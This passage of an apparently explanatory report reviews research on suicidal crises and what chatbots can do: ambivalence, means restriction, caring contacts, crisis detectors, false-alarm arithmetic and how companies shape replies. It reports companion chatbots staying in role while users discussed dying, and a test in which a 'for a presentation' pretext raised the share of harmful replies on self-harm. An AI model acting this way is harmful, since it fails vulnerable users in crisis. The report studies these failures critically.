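Coppersmith and colleagues did not measure suicidal behaviour, so they could not show how these short peaks relate to attempts. Their volunteers were also willing to answer questions about suicide many times a day, and many people would not be. The results do support the common clinical advice that getting through the next few hours is worthwhile, since the intensity fell for most participants. But it also came back, so a user who sounds calmer after an hour may still be at risk later that night.

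### Why an offer of help may go unused

People in a suicidal crisis often want help and reject it within the same hour. Psychologists call the underlying conflict ambivalence, which means that the person simultaneously has reasons to die and reasons to live, or at least reasons not to die. Teismann and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of suicidal people recognised such an internal debate. Their model divides a crisis into a phase of uncertainty, a sudden transition once the person decides, and the act itself. They suppose that ambivalence continues throughout but that the decision pushes it aside.

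*Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with the accounts of 15 people in a psychiatric hospital who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. Thirteen described feeling ambivalent beforehand, and 12 described the decision as sudden. Seven were still ambivalent during the attempt, and 10 were afterwards. One woman said her doubts were "not resolved, just … silenced".

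The study is weaker evidence for the model than it appears from these numbers. The researchers based the interview questions on the model and sorted the answers into its categories, and Teismann worked on both the model and the study. Two of the 15 people interviewed did not explicitly describe ambivalence. Still, earlier studies also found that doubt can persist, with 41% to 50% of survivors saying they had felt ambivalent at the time of the attempt.

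When someone is ambivalent about suicide, their response to an offer of help can depend on when it comes. If a chatbot shows a helpline message only once, a refusal may reflect how the user feels at that moment more than a settled view. Yet the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested often stopped suggesting outside help after one refusal. Repeating the same sentence ten times is not much better, because it ignores the person's reluctance. A chatbot can respond to ambivalence when it shows in the user's writing. In *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, young people who texted a helpline often wrote that they did not want to die but could see no other way to end the pain.

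Attention also narrows near the decision. Teismann and colleagues describe an all-embracing "focus on death". Some people feel numb or detached from what they are doing, as five of the 15 Iranian patients did. When Deisenhammer and colleagues asked their 82 patients what they had thought about during the crisis, most spoke of their life or family, and only one mentioned trying to solve the problem. A person who is no longer looking for solutions may read a helpline number without seeing that it is relevant to them.

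Teismann and colleagues note that people often leave this narrowed state by accident, because the phone rings, a cat scratches at the door or a passer-by speaks to them. The Samaritans, a British helpline charity, built a public campaign on the idea that small talk from a stranger can be enough to interrupt it. None of these interruptions requires the person to want help. It is hard to know how often they work, since someone who steps back after one may never tell a researcher.

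The belief that one is a burden also undermines offers of help. For a person who thinks others would be better off without them, the reason to die is also a reason not to call anyone, because every call takes up somebody's time. More attentive help may make them feel like more of a burden. This may be part of the appeal of a chatbot, which the user does not expect to tire or worry.

*A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* includes a study of ten adolescents whose sense of being a burden varied over hours, days and weeks. In the same study, a stronger desire to die was followed by a rapid loss of control over suicidal thoughts. Ten people are far too few to establish a pattern. If these findings hold more widely, people are least able to accept help when they most need it, and a user who turns down an offer of help at the worst moment may accept it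 the next morning.

Contact with other people does not solve this by itself. Of the 82 Austrian patients, 63 had some contact with another person between the first suicidal thought and the attempt, mostly by telephone and mostly with family, a partner or friends. Only 16 of the 63 told the other person that they wanted to die, and another 25 thought they had given a hint. The people they contacted were presumably willing to help, but in most cases would have had to ask to find out that the patient was suicidal.

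### Restricting access to means

Means restriction makes it harder to obtain or reach whatever a person might use in an attempt. It protects people even if they have told nobody and no one has noticed the crisis. It also does not depend on predicting who is at risk. This is an advantage because most people who later die by suicide have not yet made the decision when a clinician assesses them, as Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*.

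Countries cannot randomly assign their citizens to different laws, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing outcomes before and after a law changes. Sri Lanka is the best-known case. *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Rajapakse, Griffiths and Christensen, 2013) reports that the national suicide rate fell from a peak of 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 23 in 2006, a decline that researchers attribute to restrictions on the most toxic pesticides.

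Non-fatal self-poisoning remained common over the same period. The policy apparently did not reduce distress or suicide attempts, but more people survived their attempts. If most had switched to an equally dangerous method, the overall suicide rate would not have halved. Other things changed in Sri Lanka during those 11 years, and comparing one country with its own past can't rule out all of them, but few other explanations would account for fewer deaths without a matching fall in attempts.

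Limits on medicine pack sizes have a smaller but measurable effect. A 1998 law reduced the amount of a common painkiller that shops in Britain could sell in one pack. In a 2013 *BMJ* study, Keith Hawton and colleagues used an interrupted time series, comparing deaths after the law with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimated that England and Wales had 43% fewer deaths involving that medicine over 11 years than the trend implied. The law doesn't stop anyone from buying more at a second shop, but the extra trip adds a delay, which may be enough when a crisis is short.

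Barriers at high-risk sites allow a more direct test of substitution, because researchers can also count deaths at nearby sites. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Jane Pirkis and colleagues, 2013) pooled nine studies. Deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at nearby sites. Because the protected sites had accounted for many more deaths, deaths by the same method still fell by 28% overall across the study cities. Some people went elsewhere, but most apparently did not.

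Substitution may be more of a problem over decades. Beezhold and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 43 years of data in which other methods gradually became more common after a series of restrictions. They also cite an international review that found short-term benefits in some studies but did not examine whether they lasted. However, Britain's overall suicide rate fell when it switched to less toxic household gas between the 1950s and the 1970s.

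These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the effect on one person separately from the effect on a population. Someone stopped by a barrier may not look for another method that night, because the crisis passes or their narrowed focus breaks. Over many years, though, people who were never stopped may learn of other methods. Means restriction can therefore save a person in crisis without permanently lowering the suicide rate.

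Beezhold and colleagues are pessimistic about suicide prevention as a whole. The British suicide rate was 10.9 per 100,000 in 1996 and 11.4 in 2023, while deaths from heart disease and cancer fell sharply over the same period. This is a good reason not to expect too much of any single measure, including a chatbot safeguard. But a flat rate doesn't show that the measures failed, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without them.

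### Caring contacts

Like means restriction, caring contacts require nothing of the person, but unlike it, they are meant to offer support. After a crisis, a health service sends the person a short message saying that it has not forgotten them, and sends more over the following months or years. The recipient need not reply, attend an appointment or agree that they have a problem.

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom reported the original trial in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (2001). Of 3,005 people hospitalized in San Francisco for depression or suicidal feelings, they selected the 843 who had refused further treatment. About half of this group received a letter at least four times a year for five years, and the rest received nothing.

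In each of the five years, the suicide rate was lower among those who received letters. The difference was statistically significant over the first two years (p = 0.04), then shrank and had disappeared by the fourteenth year. A p-value of 0.04 is modest evidence, and suicide is rare enough that a few deaths either way would have changed the result. Even so, very few interventions have reduced suicide deaths in a randomised trial, and this one consisted of short letters to people who had refused ongoing care.

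Later trials have not settled the matter:

- **Australia.** Gregory Carter and colleagues (2005), in *Postcards from the EDge project*, sent eight postcards over a year to patients who had been in hospital after self-harm. Among 772 patients, the share who harmed themselves again hardly differed between the groups (15.1% with postcards and 17.3% without), but the total number of repeat episodes was about half as high in the postcard group.
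- **New Zealand.** Annette Beautrais and colleagues (2010), in *Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm*, tried a similar scheme with 327 patients. They found no effect once they had adjusted for how often the patients had harmed themselves before.
- **United States.** Katherine Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent supportive text messages to 658 soldiers and marines with suicidal thoughts. The messages made no difference to the main outcomes, though fewer recipients attempted suicide during the year (9% against 15%).
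- **Five low- and middle-income countries.** A World Health Organization trial with 1,867 patients combined an hour of information with up to nine calls or visits. Over 18 months, 0.2% of those patients died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who had the usual care.

Allison Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled 12 trials of letters, postcards, calls and crisis cards in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*. People who received them had about a third fewer repeat episodes of self-harm, but the pooled results did not clearly show that fewer people harmed themselves again or died. Milner and colleagues did not recommend the contacts for general use. Beezhold and colleagues, however, list active outreach after discharge or self-harm among the measures that reduce suicidal behaviour.

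Much of the disagreement stems from small numbers. The Sri Lankan part of the WHO trial had about 300 patients, and Rajapakse and colleagues report that only 4% of those with usual care, around six people, attempted suicide again within 18 months, too few for any intervention to show a clear benefit. The trials also enrolled different kinds of patients. The original letters went to people with no other care, whereas many later recipients were already in treatment, so a postcard could add less. Caring contacts probably help some people, cost little and are unlikely to do much harm, but the evidence that they save lives is weak.

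### What a chatbot can copy

Withholding dangerous details is the closest a chatbot comes to means restriction. A refusal applies equally to a person who has planned for years and one who decided five minutes ago. Unlike a law that changes what shops sell to everyone, though, a refusal closes only one source of information, and the user can try a search engine or another chatbot. The research on pack sizes and barriers suggests that a modest obstacle can still matter, because many people do not go on to the next option. The effect may not be as large for information as for physical access.

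A chatbot can't make a user wait, but it can also help time to pass by keeping the conversation on the next few minutes. For most people in the phone surveys, the intensity fell within a few hours. If time passes as slowly in a crisis as Caceda found, "wait until tomorrow" may sound unbearable, and a shorter span would be easier to accept. But hours of conversation that deepen the user's despair, or keep them from people who could help, would be worse than a short exchange.

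A chatbot is better placed than most relatives to take the initiative. Many of the Austrian patients spoke to someone during the crisis without mentioning it, and a person who is afraid of the answer may not ask. A chatbot can ask directly whenever the conversation gives it reason to, and raise the subject again after a refusal. It can interrupt the user's narrowed focus, as a ringing phone might, and offer help in a way that doesn't require the user to feel entitled to it. These measures remove steps the user would otherwise have to take, but the user still has to keep reading.

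Follow-up is the least used of these possibilities. Most chatbots only reply to messages, so a user who closes the app at the height of a crisis receives no further contact. The phone surveys suggest checking again within hours, and the caring contact trials suggest sending a few undemanding messages over the following months. But the letters, postcards and texts in those trials came from health services, on behalf of people who had chosen to write. A user may feel nothing when they receive a message they know is automatic, or may mistake it for marketing. People who already feel that nobody takes them seriously could find it insulting. Motto and Bostrom's patients received a letter every few months, so the trial does not support daily notifications, which might mainly bring a lonely user back to the app.

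A chatbot cannot remove dangerous objects from a home or be physically present, two of the most useful things that people do in a crisis. Family members found 12 of the 15 Iranian patients and took them to hospital. A chatbot can ask the user to put distance between themselves and anything dangerous, or to go and sit with someone, but both requests rely on the person in crisis to act. A safety plan made on a calmer day can get some of this done in advance. Otherwise another person has to come, and if the user won't call anyone, somebody else must decide whether to call without the user's consent.

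## Detecting a crisis from what a user writes

A chatbot can take the initiative with a distressed user only if software first detects the distress, usually from text alone. Detectors do this fairly well when people write openly about how they feel, but they do worse with hints, exaggeration and private slang. No method predicts with much accuracy who will go on to attempt suicide.

### Recognising distress and predicting an attempt

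Predicting whether someone will attempt suicide in the coming weeks or months is much harder than recognising from their words whether they are in crisis now.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) pooled 365 studies from five decades and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that period. The researchers recommended shifting to machine learning, which can combine many risk factors at once.

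The results since then have been disappointing. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models, using data from more than 14 million people. Most models were good at ranking patients by risk, but in most, 1% or fewer of the people labelled high-risk died by suicide. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 newer studies. In the studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

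A model can rank people well by suicide risk and still be wrong about most of those it flags, because suicide is rare even among high-risk patients. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model in which the 5% of mental health specialist visits scored as highest risk accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. But within 90 days, only 0.26% of the patients in that group died by suicide, and 5.4% attempted it.

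Clinicians are not much better at predicting suicide attempts. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, their judgment of who would attempt suicide within a month had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.67. This means that if one patient who made an attempt and one who did not are picked at random, there is a 67% chance that the clinician rated the first as higher risk. The figure was 60% for attempts within six months, and guessing would give 50%.

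Some researchers think this verdict is too harsh. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics focus too much on positive predictive value. A model can give a probability instead of a label, and the clinical context determines how high that probability should be before anyone acts. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, found five models that performed well on new data, though researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models in that way. The argument is sound for easy and harmless responses, such as a kinder reply, but a low probability can't justify sending the police. Most of these models also rely on health records, which a chatbot company does not normally have.

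Recognizing a current crisis is easier than predicting a suicide because the evidence is already in the text. Such crises are also much more common than suicide deaths. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users express explicit suicidal planning or intent in a given week, whereas about 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year. Researchers can also check a detector's results by having clinicians read the same text, without waiting months to see what happens.

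*aipsy-judge* (2026) reports a test in which three language models graded 3,000 items from chatbot conversations. The models disagreed on only 204 items about whether a crisis was present, but they agreed much less about how well the chatbot had handled it. Their agreement does not prove that they were right, because models can share the same mistakes. Claude flagged a crisis more often than GPT-5 did, in 16.2% of the items compared with 10.7%.

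In the phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues, suicidal intent often faded within hours. A detector can give a company good reason to respond to what a user has just written, but it does not predict how the user will be over the coming week.

### Single messages

The simplest detectors take one message and return a label, such as "crisis" or "no crisis". *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the health technology company Verily, which uses a large language model with detailed clinical instructions. The model first checks whether the message shows any crisis, then assigns one or more types of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and violence towards others.

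To test the filter, the team had language models write 1,800 short messages. Half expressed a crisis, and half were ordinary health queries about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. Two clinicians labelled every message. The team then repeated the test on 794 messages that people had written for a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. These were either about suicide and self-harm or harmless counterparts. The team also ran both sets through two general-purpose filters, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA.

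| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Sensitivity, human-written messages | Specificity, human-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

In the first test, the Verily filter missed only nine crisis messages and raised seven false alarms, but the test was easy. About 91% of the crisis messages expressed the risk directly, and few questions about insurance sound like a crisis. The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels, which also suggests there were few hard cases. On the human-written messages, false alarms rose from 7 to 56, even though that set had fewer than half as many harmless messages.

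The comparison with the other two filters also needs some care, because neither was built to recognise everything the Verily team counted as a crisis. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged under 10% of the messages about neglect, which it was not meant to detect. The gap was smaller but still large on suicide alone, where Verily's filter caught 94% of the messages, NVIDIA's 76% and OpenAI's 68%. NVIDIA had trained its filter partly on the second dataset, which may have raised its results there.

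Nelson and colleagues cite clinicians' poor record in studies as a reason why crises are hard to detect. But those studies measured how well clinicians predicted later suicide attempts, so they provide little evidence about whether a clinician can recognise an open statement of despair.

A detector that processes one message at a time will miss warning signs that depend on earlier messages. A question about travel or medicine may be harmless on its own but alarming if the user wrote ten messages earlier about saying goodbye to a friend. "I'm fine now, thanks" could mean that the crisis has ended or that the user has decided to stop talking about it.

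### Whole conversations

A conversation-level detector reads each new message together with everything before it. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Sword Health, a digital care company, in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A small, fast classifier sorts each message into safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it flags the message, a slower model checks for false alarms such as metaphors, exaggeration and past events that carry no current risk. The system gives the chatbot instructions for a crisis only after this second check.

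The team tested the system on 662 simulated conversations based on real people's accounts of their mental health. Five psychologists labelled the conversations turn by turn. The system's sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 85%. The psychologists mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but when they disagreed about the turn where it first appeared, they were about two turns apart on average, so there may be no single correct moment for a detector to react.

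Accuracy did not fall in longer conversations, but the longest category was 19 turns or more, and people who confide in a chatbot for months may write thousands of messages. Three quarters of the simulated conversations contained risk. Far fewer do in real use, so a specificity of 85% would produce many false alarms among ordinary users.

Evidence from real conversations is rarer. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for its maker, Slingshot AI, and all the users had agreed to share their data. Ash has two independent safeguards. The chatbot can recognise risk and suggest a crisis line. A classifier also scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if a second model confirms the risk.

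To find cases the classifier had missed, the team had another language model judge every conversation four times. In the first batch of 10,000, psychologists reviewed every conversation that this model had flagged at least once and the classifier had not. In the second batch, they reviewed only those the model had flagged at least three times, because the first batch had produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing.

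The psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. The classifier caught 456 of the conversations flagged by the judge. Nobody checked whether those 456 were real cases, but even if they all were, its sensitivity among the flagged conversations would be at most 85%. This is well below the 99% that Verily's filter achieved on simulated messages, though the two tests used different detectors and different definitions.

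The chatbot made up for most of these misses, giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and one of them ended with the user promising to contact another person. One user of Ash explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered help. A language model that already has the conversation as context can therefore detect a crisis better than a separate filter, and two detectors with different weaknesses can each catch cases the other misses.

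The audit can't show that misses are rare overall. Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, all of which had received crisis resources. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that missed cases probably make up less than 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample contained any such risk, so a miss rate of 0.5% would be about half the rate of risk found in the sample, and six cases are too few to rule that out.

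Detecting a crisis is also of little use if the product immediately returns to its normal behavior. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user discussed suicidal plans with a real companion chatbot. A content filter interrupted only after 18 turns, and the conversation returned to the same subject in the next turn. The user received no crisis resources. Ash, by contrast, stays in a more cautious mode for up to five turns after its classifier confirms a risk, or until the session ends. Five turns may still be too few for a crisis that lasts hours.

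### Separate conversations

Someone may describe their despair on Monday and open a new chat on Tuesday with a question that looks harmless by itself. A detector that sees only the second chat would miss the risk. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation.

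OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary personalisation, which stores details such as a user's job or tastes. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long the note should affect replies. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes.

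OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it had designed to imitate high-risk situations. It measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply:

- In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, performance improved by 50%. In those about harm to others, it improved by 16%.
- Across separate conversations, performance on suicide and self-harm improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. On harm to others, it improved by 52%.
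- In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI did not publish the rates from which these improvements started. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model still failing in most cases. OpenAI also did not publish how often the system creates a note about someone who was never at risk. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so false notes probably don't spoil many conversations. However, that comparison was not designed to find the few users whom a false note might affect badly.

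The lower score for factual accuracy is a particular concern because the notes persist. A misreading within one conversation may last only a minute, and the user can correct it. But if a note wrongly records a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, ChatGPT may treat later questions as suspicious, and the novelist may never learn why.

It is hard to say how long the system should keep a note. In the phone surveys, the desire to die predicted later desire to die for up to about 20 hours afterward, which suggests keeping a note at least until the next day. People whose suicidal thoughts return over many years might benefit from a much longer memory, but most people would not want a company to keep a record of their crisis indefinitely. A note also can't include warning signs that the system missed in the first conversation, or that the user gave to a different company's chatbot.

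### Drift in the chatbot's own replies

The detectors described so far look for signs of danger in what the user writes. A chatbot's replies can also make a conversation worse, for instance by repeatedly agreeing that things are hopeless, even if no single reply breaks a rule. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The chatbot stayed in a romantic role and responded with affection when he hinted at dying. Its replies were not abusive, so a filter for toxic language would not have flagged them.

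Park and colleagues developed a method called GAUGE to detect this kind of drift. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, calculating at each step how probable every possible next piece is. GAUGE looks up these probabilities for a fixed list of emotional words, whether or not the model uses them. It can therefore detect a reply that leans towards despair even when the text contains no alarming words.

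The method first has to learn which leanings are harmful. For each of a large number of example dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful, it averages the (logarithmic) probabilities of the emotional words over the chatbot's whole reply. This gives a list of numbers, *z*, with one number for each word. It then updates a risk profile, *λ*, using the rule

*λ* ← (1 − *β*)*λ* + *αSẑ*

where *ẑ* is *z* rescaled to length 1, and *S* is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one. Harmful examples pull the profile towards their own pattern and safe ones push it away. The constant *α* sets how much each example counts, and *β* sets how quickly earlier examples fade.

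The profile stays fixed during a live conversation. GAUGE compares each new reply with this profile by calculating cos(*λ*, *z*), a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the reply leans in the harmful direction. A second score measures how strongly the reply dwells on risky emotions, even if its direction has hardly changed. The calculation reuses numbers the model has already produced, so it adds only 2–3% to the running time.

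The results are modest. On a public set of dialogues in which the danger depends mostly on context, the best version of GAUGE had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter from Meta. An AUC of 0.67 means that GAUGE would score a random harmful dialogue above a random safe one about two times in three. Park and colleagues gave each dialogue a single score, so the test does not show whether the method can track a slow decline over weeks.

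GAUGE did much better on a second test of 299 requests that a chatbot should refuse if a child makes them. The chatbot failed to refuse 6% of them with GAUGE and 97% with Llama Guard. But the test included no requests that the chatbot should answer, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

GAUGE's main weakness in a crisis is that it can rate an empathetic reply as harmful. If a supportive reply acknowledges that the user feels hopeless, the words for hopelessness raise the risk score. A company that trained its chatbot to keep this score low might get one that changes the subject whenever someone is sad. The fixed word list also misses slang and emojis, which are common in teenagers' messages. GAUGE is an interesting way to measure a chatbot's contribution to a crisis, but it is not accurate enough to be the only basis for deciding whether to intervene.

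### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only 11.9% of the flagged users are in crisis.

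A human reviewer who reads every flagged case and is right 95% of the time, both about people in crisis and about people who are not, would remove most of the false alarms.

| Stage | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 | 0.15% |
| After the classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 | 11.9% |
| After the reviewer | about 1,283 | about 499 | about 1,782 | 72% |

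The share of correct flags rises to 72%, but the reviewer dismisses about 67 people who are in crisis. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%, because both the classifier and the reviewer must now recognize a case.

The workload is a bigger obstacle. With 800 million weekly users, somewhat fewer than NPR's estimate for ChatGPT, the classifier would flag about 9.1 million people a week. If each case took five minutes to read, the company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would still escalate about 400,000 people who were not in crisis, and the classifier and reviewers together would miss about 174,000 people in crisis.

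The calculation assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make mistakes independently, which is probably false. A classifier tends to wrongly flag messages that resemble a crisis, such as those quoting a bleak song or describing a past suicide attempt, and these are harder for a reviewer to judge too. If reviewers correctly dismissed only 80% of the false flags instead of 95%, the share of correct flags would fall from 72% to 39%.

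A company can reduce false flags by making the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more people in crisis. If a stricter setting raised specificity to 99.9% but lowered sensitivity to 70%, about half of the flags would be correct, and the weekly number of flags for 800 million users would fall to 1.6 million. The classifier would also miss 360,000 people in crisis each week instead of 120,000. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

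Real detectors show the same effect. In the random sample of Ash conversations, the judging model caught all six real cases and had a specificity of 99.2%, yet only 6 of the 11 conversations it flagged were real cases. Risk was nearly seven times as common in that sample as in OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. At OpenAI's rate, with the same accuracy, only about 15% of the model's flags would be correct. Nelson and colleagues projected that if 0.5% of messages came from people in crisis, 38% of the flags from Verily's filter would be correct at the specificity it achieved on simulated messages, but only 3% at its lower specificity on human-written ones.

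These figures also depend on whether accuracy is measured per message, per conversation or per user. A filter that classifies each message separately has many chances to be wrong about the same person. With a specificity of 99% per message and independent errors, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. A company that quotes an accuracy figure should therefore say which unit it used.

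The harm from a false flag depends on what the system does in response. If it only makes the next reply more careful, most people will barely notice a mistake, and a classifier can be worth having even if most of its flags are false. But contacting a relative because of a flag that unreliable would be indefensible in most cases.

### Language that detectors misread

People often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, which makes them harder to detect. Only 8.9% of the crisis messages in the Verily test were ambiguous, and 8.6% contained slang or masked language, such as "unalive" for suicide. Hints may be more common in real conversations. Among the Austrian patients who had contact with someone shortly before their suicide attempt, more thought they had hinted at wanting to die than said so openly. A test that consists mostly of direct statements will overestimate how many people like these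 patients a detector would find.

The opposite mistake is to take exaggeration literally. In *Copewell* (2026), a small test of another mental health system, the crisis detector tended to treat expressions of frustration as signs of danger and scored only 68% on these cases. The same report gives a precision of 100%, meaning that every crisis alert was appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with these false alarms. Headline figures from small tests by developers deserve some suspicion.

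Fiction is harder to interpret than exaggeration because the same passage can be a story, a confession or both. One user may need a convincing scene about despair for a story, while another may describe their own plans through a character because it feels safer. The rest of the conversation may help distinguish them, for instance if the character shares the user's job and recent divorce. In role-play, playing a character can also keep the chatbot from responding to a crisis. The companion chatbot whose filter interrupted after 18 turns had been answering as a character called Marcus, narrating his shock at what he heard instead of getting the user any help.

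People can also use a harmless purpose as a pretext, and a single sentence of explanation can change how some models treat a dangerous request. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models about self-harm and suicide, then claimed that the answers were for a presentation. The share of potentially harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and from 0.4% to 10.0% for Ash. It fell slightly for GPT-5.2, from 29.0% to 23.0%. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety layers of the finished products, so users might see different rates.

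Little is known about whether detectors work equally well across dialects. The closest evidence is a study, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), which found that models that predict suicide from health records may be less accurate for Black and Native American patients. The researchers pointed to unequal access to health care, which leaves gaps in some people's records. A text classifier doesn't need those records, but it could have a comparable problem if its training data contained few examples of how some groups write. Nelson and colleagues included misspellings, texting shorthand and emojis in their simulated messages, but these don't test dialect.

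Their test was also entirely in English. They note that language models often transfer well between languages. This may be true for direct statements, but it is less likely for idioms, euphemisms and slang about suicide. The filter's specificity dropped by 13 percentage points between two sets of English messages, so it may also be different in Hindi or Portuguese.

All of the detectors discussed here work on text, so they would need a transcript of any spoken conversation. A transcript records the words "I'm all right" but loses the crying, long pause or slurred speech that would worry a human listener. Software could in principle analyse the sound too, but a tired voice, a cold or a disability might set off a false alarm, and a company would need much better evidence than now exists before relying on this analysis.

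Some users may hide their distress because they have learned that certain words bring up a helpline message or end the chat, and no detector can find what they leave out. Companies therefore have a practical reason to avoid responding clumsily to flagged messages, because a user who feels punished for speaking openly may choose different words next time and be harder to detect.

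## How the model should reply once it recognises a crisis

When a chatbot recognises a crisis, its next reply reaches the user before any counsellor, relative or reviewer can. In recent tests, most models rarely wrote anything harmful at that point, but they were much less reliable at calming the person or directing them to the right kind of help.

### How companies shape the reply

Companies shape much of a model's reply in advance by training it to follow a behaviour guide, which sets out how it should act. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) explains that these guides differ on how far a model may go beyond what the user asked for. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to protect users' interests and to share information they would want even if they have not asked for it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the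 model should assume that users value things like kindness, but never override what the user or developer has asked for. If someone wants help with an essay and mentions that they have stopped eating, Anthropic's guidelines give the model a clearer reason to ask about the eating.

Training then teaches the model to follow the guide. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice replies, and rewards for good ones make similar replies more likely later. Anthropic bases these rewards partly on people's feedback and partly on its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. The people giving feedback are presumably calm, so they may favour a fuller reply than someone in crisis can use.

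A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, and companies can change it without retraining the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at replying to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely fixed this. But the updates cover only people who use Claude through Anthropic's own site, so another company that builds an app on the same model has to write its own instructions.

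Therapeutic instructions in a system prompt may not improve how a model handles risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal system prompt with a therapeutic one in 61 matched pairs. The therapeutic prompt improved the handling of risk in 24 pairs and worsened it in 37. The largest gains, including one of almost 18 points out of 100, were in weak models. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the exact model they will use.

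The model can also refuse only the dangerous part of a request. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be unsafe. Suppose a user describes a painful break-up and asks for details that could help them hurt themselves. The model can withhold the details but still talk about the break-up, ask whether the user is safe and offer help. A flat refusal would end the conversation just after the user had revealed the danger. OpenAI also runs classifiers that block replies that violate the model's safety training. The company acknowledged that some unsafe replies got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

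Finally, a company can switch the conversation to a model that handles crises better, without the user having to do anything, but it is hard to know which model that is. In tests that OpenAI published in November 2025, its slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored 0.96 on messages about the intent to self-harm, and the faster GPT-5 Instant scored 0.89. On signs of psychosis or mania, the reasoning model scored only 0.47 and the faster one 0.94. Sending every crisis to the reasoning model would therefore have made replies to psychosis far worse. Vowels and colleagues also found no general benefit from extra reasoning, which improved the handling of risk in 9 matched pairs and worsened it in 21.

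### Checking replies against fixed rules

Training makes a good reply likely but does not guarantee one, so some researchers add a separate check before the user sees the reply. In the version that Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues describe in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules:

- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
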